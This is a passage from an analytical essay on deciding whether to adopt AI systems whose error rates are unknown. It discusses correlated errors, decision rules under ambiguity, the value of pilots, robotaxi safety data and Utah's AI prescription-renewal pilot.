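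Rare situations can disappear from an average in the same way. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that Waymos in Atlanta and Austin drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo updated its software by 17 November 2025, but most of the reported incidents happened after that date, and in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so the crash statistics for those cities would be the same without the problem, and they don't measure the danger to children getting off buses.

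Average error rates also ignore how bad each error is. Suppose staff are wrong in 2% of cases and each error costs $1,000, while a program is wrong in 1% of cases, but one in 20 of its errors costs $50,000 and the rest cost $1,000. The program makes half as many errors, but they cost about 70% more in total. The available evidence on the real systems suggests the opposite pattern, with severe errors reduced more than errors overall. Waymo's reduction is larger for serious crashes than for injury crashes in general. In MASAI, the AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), though chance could explain each of these differences.

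Robotaxis have fewer injury crashes partly because they often have nobody inside to hurt. In about half of the police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo was empty. Among crashes above a certain severity, Jang found that somebody was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. For driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which they go off have also fallen by 82%. This suggests that most of the reduction in injury crashes is real.

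Robotaxis also add miles by driving empty. If a robotaxi drives two empty miles for every three with a passenger (an invented ratio), a crash rate 68% lower per mile driven is only 47% lower per mile with a passenger. The second figure is more relevant to a city deciding whether robotaxis should replace private cars, which always carry at least a driver.

### Errors that happen together

Suppose an office decides 1,000 cases a day. Its staff are wrong in 2% of cases, independently of one another, so they make about 20 mistakes a day and almost never more than 35. A model is wrong in only 0.5% of cases on ordinary days, but on one day in 200 it gets every case wrong, perhaps because of a faulty update. Its average number of mistakes a day is

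(199 × 5 + 1 × 1,000) / 200 ≈ 10

or about 1%, half the rate of the staff. The office tries the model for 100 days.

| Bad days during the trial | Chance | Error rate the office measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 0.5% |
| One | 30% | 1.5% |
| Two or more | 9% | 2.5% or higher |

The first figure is 0.995^100. The trial almost never gives the right answer of 1%. In the most likely case, the office counts about 500 errors in 100,000 decisions and calculates a 95% range of 0.46% to 0.54%, which looks very precise but excludes the true rate. The usual formula assumes 100,000 independent cases, but for detecting bad days the trial has a sample of only 100 days. The office would need 598 days for a 95% chance of seeing a bad day, by the zero-failure calculation, however many cases it decided each day.

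Although the model makes half as many errors overall, its bad day may still matter, depending on what happens to the errors. If each is a late payment that somebody corrects when the customer complains, the average is a fair summary. Suppose instead that the office can repair at most 50 mistakes a day, and any others do permanent harm. The staff's 20 daily mistakes do no lasting damage, but the model's bad day permanently harms 950 people, an average of nearly five a day over the whole period.

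The concentration of mistakes can also help, because a complete failure is easy to spot if the results are visible, whereas twenty scattered mistakes may go unnoticed for years. If the office notices after 100 cases and hands the other 900 to its staff, the model's average falls to under 0.6%. This works only when mistakes show up within hours. If a cancer-detection program failed and cleared everyone for a day, about six in every 1,000 women would have a cancer that screening normally finds, and it might be two years before anyone knew.

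Robotaxi fleets have had failures of this type, although none as extreme. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* describes a recall of 3,791 cars in spring 2026, after one of them drove into a flooded stretch of road. Regulators estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the fault. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars in June because the software could fail to recognise freeway construction zones, and again all of them were affected. When a human driver misjudges a flood, we learn little about whether the next driver would. However, a company can correct a shared fault everywhere at once. Waymo restricted its whole fleet on the day of the flood incident.

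The power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 came closer to the invented bad day. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo said that too many cars asked at once for its staff to answer, Smart Cities Dive reports. Cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds doing so during an earthquake or a fire. Waymo also said that its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dead signals that day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Even a low failure rate at each junction caused serious disruption, because the failures came in the same few hours and drew on the same staff.

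Errors can also concentrate on the same people. Suppose the only five banks in an area each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will refuse one good applicant in 100,000. If they all use the same model, all five will refuse one in ten. Each bank's error rate is 10% in both cases. Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this "outcome homogenization" and found in experiments that training models on the same data made it worse.

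Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that when several firms choose from the same applicants, all of them can end up with worse choices by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. Firms that judge separately make different mistakes, so one may recognise a good candidate whom another overlooked, which cannot happen when they all use the same ranking. A trial at a single firm would show that the algorithm is more accurate but would miss this effect.

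Buying from different suppliers may not restore the variety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

### When nobody has measured the people either

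The human error rate in these comparisons is often as hard to know as the machine's. Nobody knows how many cancers Sweden's radiologists would have recognised if they had read every image perfectly, and about half of all American crashes go unreported. It is also unclear which people the machine should be compared with. Average drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so a machine can beat that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Teoh and colleagues regard both comparisons as legitimate, but mileage data for sober drivers don't exist. Waymo says they don't exist for taxi and ride-hailing drivers either, the people its service most directly replaces.

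The human baseline also changes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that American road deaths rose from 1.11 to 1.37 per 100 million miles during the pandemic. A machine with a constant rate of 1.2 would have gone from worse than the human average to better than it.

Not knowing the staff's error rate weakens the case for a new system as much as the case against it. Supporters sometimes argue that it is unfair to demand the system's error rate when nobody has measured the staff's. They have a point, because keeping the staff is also a decision with unknown errors, and habit doesn't make it safe. But if all anyone knows is that the staff and the system are each wrong in 1% to 10% of cases, the system's error rate could be nine percentage points lower than the staff's or nine points higher.

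The error rates of people and of a new system are also unknown in different ways. People have been driving for over a century, and the deaths their mistakes cause are already counted in national statistics, which limits how large the harm can be. There is no such record for a new system. People's mistakes are also usually less alike than a system's, though a whole profession can make the same mistake, as surgeons did with radical mastectomy.

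Many offices can easily measure the error rates of both their staff and the program. The organisation can mix decisions made by each, chosen at random from similar cases, and have experts judge them without knowing which came from the program. As in the insurer's audits, about 1,800 decisions from each would usually be enough to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 2%. Half of that work measures the staff's error rate, which the organisation already had reason to know before it considered using the program.

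## Rules for choosing when the error rate is unknown

Comparing a program with the staff it would replace takes time and labels, and an organisation often has to choose without them. People who favour the new system then tend to argue like this:

1. The system's expected harm is lower than the baseline's.
2. An organisation should choose the option with the lower expected harm.
3. A reasoned estimate is enough to show that the expected harm is lower, even if nobody has measured the error rate.
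4. So the organisation should adopt the system.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each premise is open to dispute. Suppose the staff of a benefits office are wrong in 5% of cases. The office thinks a program would be wrong in between 1% and 12% of cases, and its best guess is 4%. A small test could easily produce roughly these figures, since three errors in 75 cases give an estimate of 4% with a 95% range from about 1% to 11%.

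### Acting on the best guess

Expected harm is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. If every error does the same harm, the office should expect 40 errors in 1,000 cases from the program and 50 from its staff, so it should adopt the program.

The uncertainty about the 4% makes no difference to this calculation. If the program's error rate were equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the next applicant would face a 4% chance of a wrong decision, just as if the rate were known to be 4%. And while the office waits for a measurement, its staff will, by its own estimate, make ten more errors in every 1,000 cases than the program would. This is a strong argument, and organisations rely on something like it whenever they hire a person whose error rate they haven't measured.

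The program's advantage would vanish, though, if its errors did 25% more harm on average than the staff's. The program also has to beat the best available alternative, which may not be the staff as they work now. If a checklist would cut their error rate to 3%, the office should introduce the checklist. And if an office tries ten programs on small samples and picks the one with the fewest errors, that program was probably lucky, and its true error rate is likely to be higher than the best guess.

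Choosing the option with the lower expected harm is easiest to defend for an organisation that makes many separate choices. If its best guesses are right on average, its good and bad luck will roughly cancel out. A government that adopts one model for a whole country can't count on this, particularly if the model's errors are correlated. If 1,000 errors in one day do more than 1,000 times the harm of a single error, the calculation should include the extra harm, but this requires an estimate of how likely such a day is.

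The office also has to justify the 4% figure. If it knew only that the error rate was between 1% and 12%, it might treat every rate in that range as equally likely. The average would then be 6.5%, and the office would keep its staff. It might instead treat every doubling as equally likely, so that a rate between 1% and 2% was as probable as one between 5% and 10%. The average would then be 4.4%, and the office would adopt the program. Both assumptions are meant to express ignorance, and the evidence doesn't favour either.

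Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that it is irrational to pick a probability arbitrarily and then act as if it had some support. They imagine a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard set for newborns. The vaccine prevents deaths from a virus but sometimes kills, and nobody knows how likely either outcome is. The official could invent two probabilities and compare them, but that would make the decision look better founded than it was.

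The office's 4% figure isn't arbitrary in this sense if it comes from a test on the right kind of cases, but it is much closer to arbitrary if it comes from a supplier's brochure or a benchmark for another task. A reasoned estimate can therefore be enough, depending on the evidence behind it, and an organisation should be able to say what evidence would have led it to a different number.

### Known and unknown odds

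Economists call uncertainty "ambiguity" when the probabilities are unknown. The term comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1961 described a set of bets that many people find hard to reconcile with expected value. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. You bet on a colour, draw one ball, and win $100 if it matches.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
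| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that red is more likely. Adding yellow to each bet improves both by the same amount, so the person should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". This follows from the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which the statistician Leonard Savage derived the rule of maximising expected utility. Ellsberg reports in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that a number of thoughtful people, including Savage, stuck to their choices even after he had pointed out the conflict.

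Ambiguity comes in degrees. Ellsberg says it depends on how much information people have, what kind it is, how reliable it is and whether it is consistent. A large sample therefore doesn't always remove ambiguity, because people may still doubt whether the sample is relevant.

### Planning for the worst

One response to ambiguity is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), gave this idea its standard form. A decision maker starts with a set C of probability distributions instead of a single one, and values an option f by its lowest expected utility over the set:

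V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

Under this rule, the office chooses the option with the highest V, hence the name maxmin. If C contains only one distribution, this is the same as maximising expected utility. If the office's set allows every error rate from 1% to 12%, the program's worst case is 120 errors in 1,000 cases and the staff's is 50, so the office refuses the program.

The rule can make the decision depend entirely on an unlikely error rate. Suppose the program's error rate lay between 1% and 5.1%. The office would still refuse it, giving up the chance to prevent 40 errors per 1,000 cases in order to avoid at most one extra. The upper end of the range is also partly a matter of convention, because it depends on the confidence level the office chooses. After three errors in 75 cases, the upper limit is about 11% at 95% confidence but 14% at 99%, and it keeps rising with the confidence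 level. A sufficiently cautious office would therefore refuse every system it hadn't tested on an enormous number of cases.

Defenders of maxmin can answer that C should contain only distributions that somebody could reasonably hold. Perhaps nobody thinks the program is certain to be wrong in 12% of cases, and every reasonable opinion puts its expected error rate between 3% and 4.8%. Under maxmin, the office would then adopt the program. This answers the charge of extremism well, but the office now has to decide which opinions are reasonable, and that choice may be as arbitrary as picking one best guess.

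Using maxmin to plan a response to future evidence can also lead the office to ignore that evidence. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) prove that in a large class of problems, keeping the status quo whatever the data show is optimal under maxmin. This is because any test can mislead. Suppose a free audit has a one-in-100 chance of wrongly clearing a program with a 6% error rate. If the office plans to adopt any program the audit clears, its expected error rate when the program's error rate is 6% is 5.01%. Keeping the staff and ignoring the audit guarantees 5%, which is a better worst case.

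The office could avoid this by narrowing its range of error rates after the audit and then applying maxmin. If the audit found 30 errors in 1,000 cases, the range would be about 2% to 4%, and the office would adopt the system. But it would then be following a plan it had rejected when it applied maxmin before the audit.

Ellsberg proposed a compromise that gives some weight to both the best guess and the worst case. In terms of error rates, the office would adopt the program if

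ρ × 4% + (1 − ρ) × 12% < 5%

where ρ, a number from 0 to 1, expresses its confidence in the best guess. Solving for ρ gives 7/8, so the office would have to put at least 87.5% of the weight on its best guess before it adopted. Better evidence should raise ρ, which makes this rule more sensible than pure maxmin. However, Ellsberg gave no method for working out how confident to be, and two careful offices could look at the same evidence and disagree.

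### Minimising regret

In decision theory, regret is the difference between an option's outcome and that of the best available option. The minimax regret rule, which Savage proposed in 1951, is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the office adopts the program and its error rate is 12%, the office makes 70 more errors in 1,000 cases than its staff would have made. If the office keeps its staff and the program's error rate would have been 1%, it makes 40 more errors than the program would have made. Under this rule, an office that must choose one or the other keeps its staff.

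It can do better by dividing the cases. Suppose it sends a randomly chosen share s of them to the program. If the program's error rate is 12%, the regret is 7s percentage points. If the rate is 1%, the regret is 4(1 − s) points, because the office should have sent the rest as well. Rates in between produce less regret than one or other of these extremes. Raising s makes one figure larger and the other smaller, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

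7s = 4(1 − s), which gives s = 4/11, or about 36%

| Choice | Errors per 1,000 if the program's rate is 1% | If it is 4% | If it is 12% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the staff | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Send every case to the program | 10 | 40 | 120 | 70 |
| Send 4/11 of cases to the program | 35 | 46 | 75 | 25 |

The economist Charles Manski developed this approach to dividing cases. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009), the share that should receive an innovation is

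(U − W) / (U − L)

where W is the known welfare under the status quo, and L and U are the lowest and highest that the innovation might achieve. Counting correct decisions as welfare, this is (99 − 95)/(99 − 88), or 4/11 again. Manski (2009), in *The 2009 Lawrence R. Klein Lecture*, shows that the rule leads planners to divide cases in a large class of other problems too.

The formula needs a small change if nobody has measured the staff's error rate either. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) gives a general version, in which the innovation's share of cases is its largest possible gain divided by the sum of its largest possible gain and its largest possible loss. If the staff's error rate might be anything from 3% to 7%, whatever the program's rate is, the program could be up to six percentage points better or nine points worse. The office should then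 send the program 6/15, or 40%, of cases.

Minimax regret is less sensitive to an unlikely worst case than maxmin is. If the upper end of the program's range rose from 12% to 23%, the share of cases sent to the program would fall from 36% to 18%, rather than to zero as under maxmin. But the rule doesn't use the best guess. The office would send 36% of cases to the program whether its best guess was 2% or 11%, which is hard to justify if the guess rests on decent evidence.

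Regret also depends on which options are available. Suppose the program's error rate is either 1% or 8%, and the office can't divide its cases. Its largest regret is 30 errors per 1,000 if it adopts the program and 40 if it keeps the staff, so it adopts the program. Then another supplier offers a rival product, which would make 20 errors per 1,000 if the original program makes 80, and 90 if the original makes 10. The largest regret rises to 60 for the original program, stays at 40 for the staff and is 80 for the rival. Adding the rival therefore leads the office to keep its staff, even though it doesn't choose the rival.

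Manski would presumably answer that regret measures how far a choice falls short of the best that was possible, and that the rival changes what was possible. That is a fair description, but it means anyone who can add an option to the list may be able to change the decision.

Minimax regret can also fail to pick a single rule when the evidence comes from elsewhere. A program might have reduced errors by three percentage points at another hospital, with a standard error of one point, while its true benefit here could differ from its true benefit there by up to three points either way. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that in cases like this, infinitely many decision rules minimise the largest expected regret. With these numbers, one such rule sends every patient to the program and another sends about 92%. They recommend the rule that divides cases least often, which here means sending everyone.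 This settles the choice among the rules they consider, but it adds a preference that isn't part of minimax regret.

Some decisions can't be divided. Manski notes that a clinician with one patient has to pick one treatment, and that countries can't confine the effects of their carbon emissions to themselves. Similarly, a city can't control most of its traffic lights with one system and the rest with another if the two would interfere. The calculation above also leaves out the cost of running two systems.

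### Whether avoiding ambiguity is irrational

People who avoid ambiguity may be counting the worst possibilities twice, because the office's best guess already includes the chance that the program is wrong in 12% of cases, weighted according to the evidence. Ellsberg anticipated this objection and imagined a reply: someone who knows that little evidence supports a best guess might happily act on it when betting pennies, but want to know how much they could reasonably expect to lose when the stakes are high.

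The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that this reply stops sounding sensible once people have to make several decisions in a row. One of their examples uses Ellsberg's urn. Suppose you have bet on "black or yellow", and before showing you the ball the organiser offers to tell you whether it is yellow. If it isn't, you may swap black for red. The chance of black would then be between 0 and 2/3, and the chance of red between 1/3 and 1, so if you plan for the worst, you will swap. But accepting the offer and then swapping is the same as betting on "red or yellow" from the start, which you had rejected. If you foresee this, you will ask the organiser not to tell you, even though the information is free.

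If you don't foresee that you will switch bets, you could lose money for certain. You might pay $1 to play the game with the chance to swap, intending to stay with black. You would then switch to red on learning that the ball wasn't yellow, and end up with a bet on "red or yellow" that you could have had for free. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also show that people with these preferences can let money they have already spent affect a later choice, even when it doesn't change what they stand to gain.

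Al-Najjar and Weinstein are right that refusing free evidence is a serious defect in a rule for approving AI systems, where everyone needs better evidence. A defender of such a rule might compare the refusal to throwing away cigarettes to protect a resolution. They reject the comparison because people can change how they handle uncertainty once they see where it leads, whereas a smoker can't reason a craving away. They expressly exclude minimax regret from their criticism.

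They also suggest that people avoid unclear odds because, in daily life, the person offering a bet often knows more than the person taking it, or can rig it. Caution is a good habit there, and people carry it over to fair urns. Buying software is more like an everyday bet than a draw from a fair urn, since a supplier who chooses which test results to publish gives the buyer reason to expect worse results than the published ones. An office can respond by raising its best guess of the error rate and still use expected value to decide.

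*Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance* (Fox and Tversky, 1995) raises a different doubt about the aversion itself. In the psychologists' experiment, people avoided vague bets when they compared them with clear ones, but the aversion seemed to disappear when they considered a vague bet alone. If ambiguity were a good reason to value a system less, it should still be one when nobody compares the system with staff who have a 5% error rate.

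None of this tells the office what its best guess should be. Gilboa and colleagues accept that the sure-thing principle is appealing and that breaking it has drawbacks. But people can satisfy all of Savage's axioms while believing that smoking is harmless, so rational beliefs need support from evidence as well as consistency. When the evidence doesn't support any particular probability, Gilboa and colleagues think there may be no perfectly rational choice, and that people can reasonably fall back on accepted practice or caution.

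Their position seems right for cases close to real ignorance, but it gives much less support to an office that has tested the program on a fair sample and only wishes the sample were larger. That office can use a known method to estimate the error rate from its evidence, and ignoring the estimate because it isn't exact would throw away information.

### The precautionary principle

Regulators and campaigners more often express caution through the precautionary principle, which has a mild form and a strict one. The Rio Declaration of 1992 takes the mild form. It says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This permits precautions without requiring a ban. Under the strict form, nobody may introduce a new technology until its supporters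 have shown that it is safe. The benefits office could not then adopt its program, because an error rate of 12% remains possible.

The standard reply is that the status quo also harms people. If the program's error rate is 1%, refusing it causes 40 unnecessary errors in every 1,000 cases. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the strict principle, applied consistently, would forbid every option, because doing nothing also carries risks. Manski similarly questions the custom of keeping the existing treatment unless there is considerable evidence for the new one, since he sees no intrinsic reason to treat wrongly adopting an innovation as worse than wrongly rejecting it.

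Wrong decisions by the office's staff are the office's own decisions, just as the program's would be. So even if causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, that difference might matter to a bystander, but it gives the office no reason to prefer its staff to the program.

Familiarity can also make the status quo look safer than it is. Ellsberg observed that people often know the risks of an established practice in detail, but that they are sometimes confident because they ignore dangerous possibilities. He acknowledged that his own rule would favour current practice over uncertain innovations, perhaps even when current practice was very risky.

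The case for precaution is stronger when a new system might cause harm that nobody can repair. A hospital or power grid operator may have a strong reason to treat the system's errors as special, but a benefits office has little reason to, because it can usually reverse a wrong payment. Anyone making this argument has to do more than point out that the error rate is unmeasured; they have to explain specifically how the irreversible harm could happen and why existing practice wouldn't cause it too.

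### What the newly harmed could say

Suppose the best guess is correct and the program makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases where the staff would make 50. If the program's errors are independent of the staff's, only about two people would receive a wrong decision either way. The program would spare about 48 people whom the staff would have wronged, but it would wrong about 38 whom the staff would have treated correctly. Any of those 38 could object to losing their benefits so that others could keep theirs.

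Contractualism is the moral theory that gives this question the most weight. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every set of principles that allows it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. People may object only on their own behalf or that of another individual, so adding up many small benefits to others cannot defeat a serious complaint. A lower total is therefore not a sufficient answer to the 38.

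But the 48 could complain just as strongly if the office kept its staff, because each of them would also lose benefits they were entitled to. Scanlon thought that numbers could decide between equally strong complaints, and on that view the office may adopt the program. When the harms are unequal, the theory gives a different answer from simply adding them up. If the program spared thousands of people a one-day delay in payment but wrongly cut off a few people's only income, those few would have the stronger complaint, however large the total benefit.

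Another answer is that nobody's identity matters when the office makes its choice. At that point the program lowers each applicant's chance of a wrong decision from 5% to 4%, so every applicant has a reason to accept it. The economist John Harsanyi defended a general form of this idea, in which an impartial person chooses as if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected, and so would want the lowest average harm.

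Critics reply that in a large population somebody is certain to be harmed, and that this person deserves a justification even if nobody knew beforehand who it would be. The person does deserve one, and the office can give it, though it will probably not be comforting. The office can tell them that it chose the option that gave them the best chance, and that the same policy would have protected them if the staff had been about to make the mistake.

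The office can say this honestly only if the risk fell for that person. In an earlier example, a program cut the overall error rate from 2% to 1% but raised it to 5% for a tenth of applicants. Members of that group had a good reason to object before anyone made a decision about them. If the office can recognise the group in advance, it can leave those cases with its staff, which would also lower the overall error rate further, to 0.7%. If the office never checked for such a group, its ignorance is a poor defence because it could have checked.

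Dividing cases at random, like making random test loans, can give two people with identical claims different answers. Manski says this treats them equally beforehand, when each has the same chance of going to the program, but not afterwards. In his extreme example, everyone in a community has a fatal disease, and doctors have two treatments but don't know which one works. Giving a person both is fatal. If the doctors give everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies. If they give each treatment to half the community, half will certainly die. Manski thinks people can reasonably argue for either policy. He adds that democracies usually insist on equal treatment afterwards but make exceptions for random tax audits, jury service and military drafts.

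An unknown error rate weakens what the office can say to the people it harms. It can say only that it believed their risk fell from 5% to 4%, and that the true figure might have been as high as 12%. Gilboa and colleagues' health official will have to face bereaved parents whether or not the babies receive the vaccine. If the official had good grounds for thinking that the vaccine would save more babies than it killed, the parents can examine those grounds, which they can't do if the official made the numbers up.

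## Piloting, waiting and the conditions for adoption

The benefits office can try its program on some cases, find out how often it is wrong, and then decide what to do with the rest.

### What a pilot is worth

Suppose the program's error rate is either 1%, with probability 8/11, or 12%, with probability 3/11. Its expected error rate is then 4%, as in the last section. The staff are wrong in 5% of cases, and the office has 100,000 cases to decide.

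| Plan | Errors if the program's rate is 1% | Errors if it is 12% | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the staff | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Adopt the program at once, for good | 1,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| Try it on 5,000 cases, then choose | 1,000 | 5,350 | 2,190 |
| Learn the rate before starting | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2,090 |

The value of information is the amount by which learning something before a decision improves the decision's expected result. Here, knowing the program's error rate beforehand would prevent about 1,910 errors compared with adopting at once. The pilot prevents nearly as many. Its only drawback is that the office makes 350 extra errors if the program turns out to be bad.

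The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described a closely related idea, now called option value, in 1974. They considered land that a developer could build on now or later, where building would permanently destroy the landscape and waiting would keep both choices open. If people expect to learn more about what the landscape is worth, a small expected profit isn't enough to justify building now, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk. The office gives up the same kind of option if it dismisses its staff on the day it adopts the program. In the example, being able to go back to them is worth about 1,810 errors.

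The pilot is valuable only if its result could change the decision. If the program's error rate could only be 1% or 4.9%, the office would adopt it whatever the pilot showed. The office must also be able to see which decisions were wrong. If it never finds out, it ends the pilot with the same best guess of 4%, adopts the program, and makes 4,000 errors on average, as it would have without the pilot.

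The figure of 2,190 also assumes that the other 95,000 cases can wait. If the staff have to decide 5,000 of them during the pilot, the total rises to about 2,330. But the pilot is much larger than it needs to be. In 100 cases the office would expect either one error or 12, and with a cut-off of five errors it would identify the right rate more than 99% of the time. Real pilots need more cases because the program's error rate may be close to the staff's, and because the worst errors may be far rarer than ordinary ones.

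### The case against waiting

While an organisation waits for better evidence, the errors of existing practice continue to harm people. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, estimated this harm for self-driving cars. They used a RAND model to compare deaths on American roads under three policies, which would let consumers use the cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. The model covered 500 scenarios for how the cars might be introduced, spread and improve (RAND, *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*).

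Waiting for 75% or 90% didn't reduce long-run deaths under any of the conditions in the report. At best the totals were about the same, and at worst waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. The 10% policy also saved more lives in the short run in nearly all conditions, according to a passage from the report quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

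Most of those lives depend on what happens after the first cars arrive. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* cites 35,200 American road deaths in a year. If cars that were 10% safer did a tenth of all driving, they would prevent about 350 deaths a year, or some 10,000 over 30 years. Saving hundreds of thousands of lives would require the cars to become much safer and more common, and RAND's researchers assume that early use speeds up the improvement. This is plausible, since real roads contain situations that engineers wouldn't think to simulate. But early use saves fewer lives if engineers can learn nearly as much from simulation and supervised test drives, and a terrible early crash could turn the public against the cars and slow their spread.

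The comparison also assumes that the 10% is known. By Kalra and Paddock's method, it would take about 50 billion miles of driving to show that a car's death rate is 10% below the human rate, and only a fleet already in wide use could cover that distance. If the cars were 10% more dangerous than human drivers and did the same tenth of all driving, they would cause about 350 extra deaths a year until somebody noticed.

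In his message of December 2025, Strigini mentioned a RAND report that favours rapid adoption, apparently this one, and raised the ethics of transferring risk between future and current users. If the first self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people on the road today also benefit, and on average early adoption transfers no risk to them. If nobody knows whether the cars are safer, early adoption moves risk from future road users to present ones. Today's passengers may accept that risk, but pedestrians are exposed to it without being asked.

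### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is letting a company, Doctronic, pilot an AI program that renews prescriptions. State and federal laws don't technically allow an AI program to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic signed its contract with the state in October 2025 and started the service in January 2026. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the program can renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a treatment. The approved list contains about 190 drugs and leaves out controlled substances and injections.

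Doctronic's main evidence was a study that its two founders helped write, covering 500 urgent-care consultations by phone or video. The program's treatment plan agreed with the doctor's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis agreed in 81%. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these results convinced the founders that the program could renew prescriptions safely, and also impressed the state's commerce department.

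The study tested a different task from the one Utah permitted. An urgent-care patient usually has a new complaint that the doctor has to diagnose. A patient renewing a prescription may have taken the same blood-pressure drug for years, and the danger is that something has changed, such as their kidneys beginning to fail. A sample of urgent-care cases can't be reweighted into a sample of renewals. The 99.2% is also a rate of agreement, so it doesn't show how often the doctor and the program were both wrong.

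The state's AI office recognised part of this problem in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), acknowledging that missing information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot does. Doctronic consults a national record of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed, but that record has no laboratory results or doctors' notes. The office answered that ordinary renewals often rely on little more information. Most states let a pharmacist supply an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone, and busy clinics approve many requests from a queue without much individual review. Current practice is a reasonable baseline, although the office noted that a local pharmacist may remember the patient.

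The memorandum also contains an informal version of the value-of-information argument. The office wrote that nobody could yet describe the program's safety in real use with confidence, partly because the patients who choose it may differ from others in unknown ways. It judged that the value of the pilot data would probably outweigh the limited remaining risks, but it did not quantify either, so nobody can check the comparison.

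The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in stages. For the first 250 patients, doctors review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every renewal after it has gone. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The company told Fierce Healthcare, however, that it would check only 10% of cases in the second stage.

The published results cover the first five months, when a doctor still reviewed every case. The program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The program referred the other 28% to a doctor, and reviewers thought 31% of the clinical referrals were too cautious. If that share applies to all the referrals, the program's decisions matched the doctors' in about 85% of cases.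 Approving every request would have matched them in about 74%.

Doctronic's results also show that 97% of recommendations were found appropriate by at least one of two doctors. But a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had asked for more information. The second doctors would probably have questioned some of the approvals if they had reviewed those too. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the program as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but if the reviewers relied on the information the program had gathered, they could all have missed the same problem, such as failing kidneys. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

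About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the system, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. A doctor had approved each prescription before the patient received it, so this record can't show how safe the system would be without that review.

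The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because doctors were still reviewing every refill, and added that it could cancel the pilot if the program missed its safety benchmarks. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported that the state later dropped two drugs from the list. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that in October a doctor still had to approve every renewal the program recommended.

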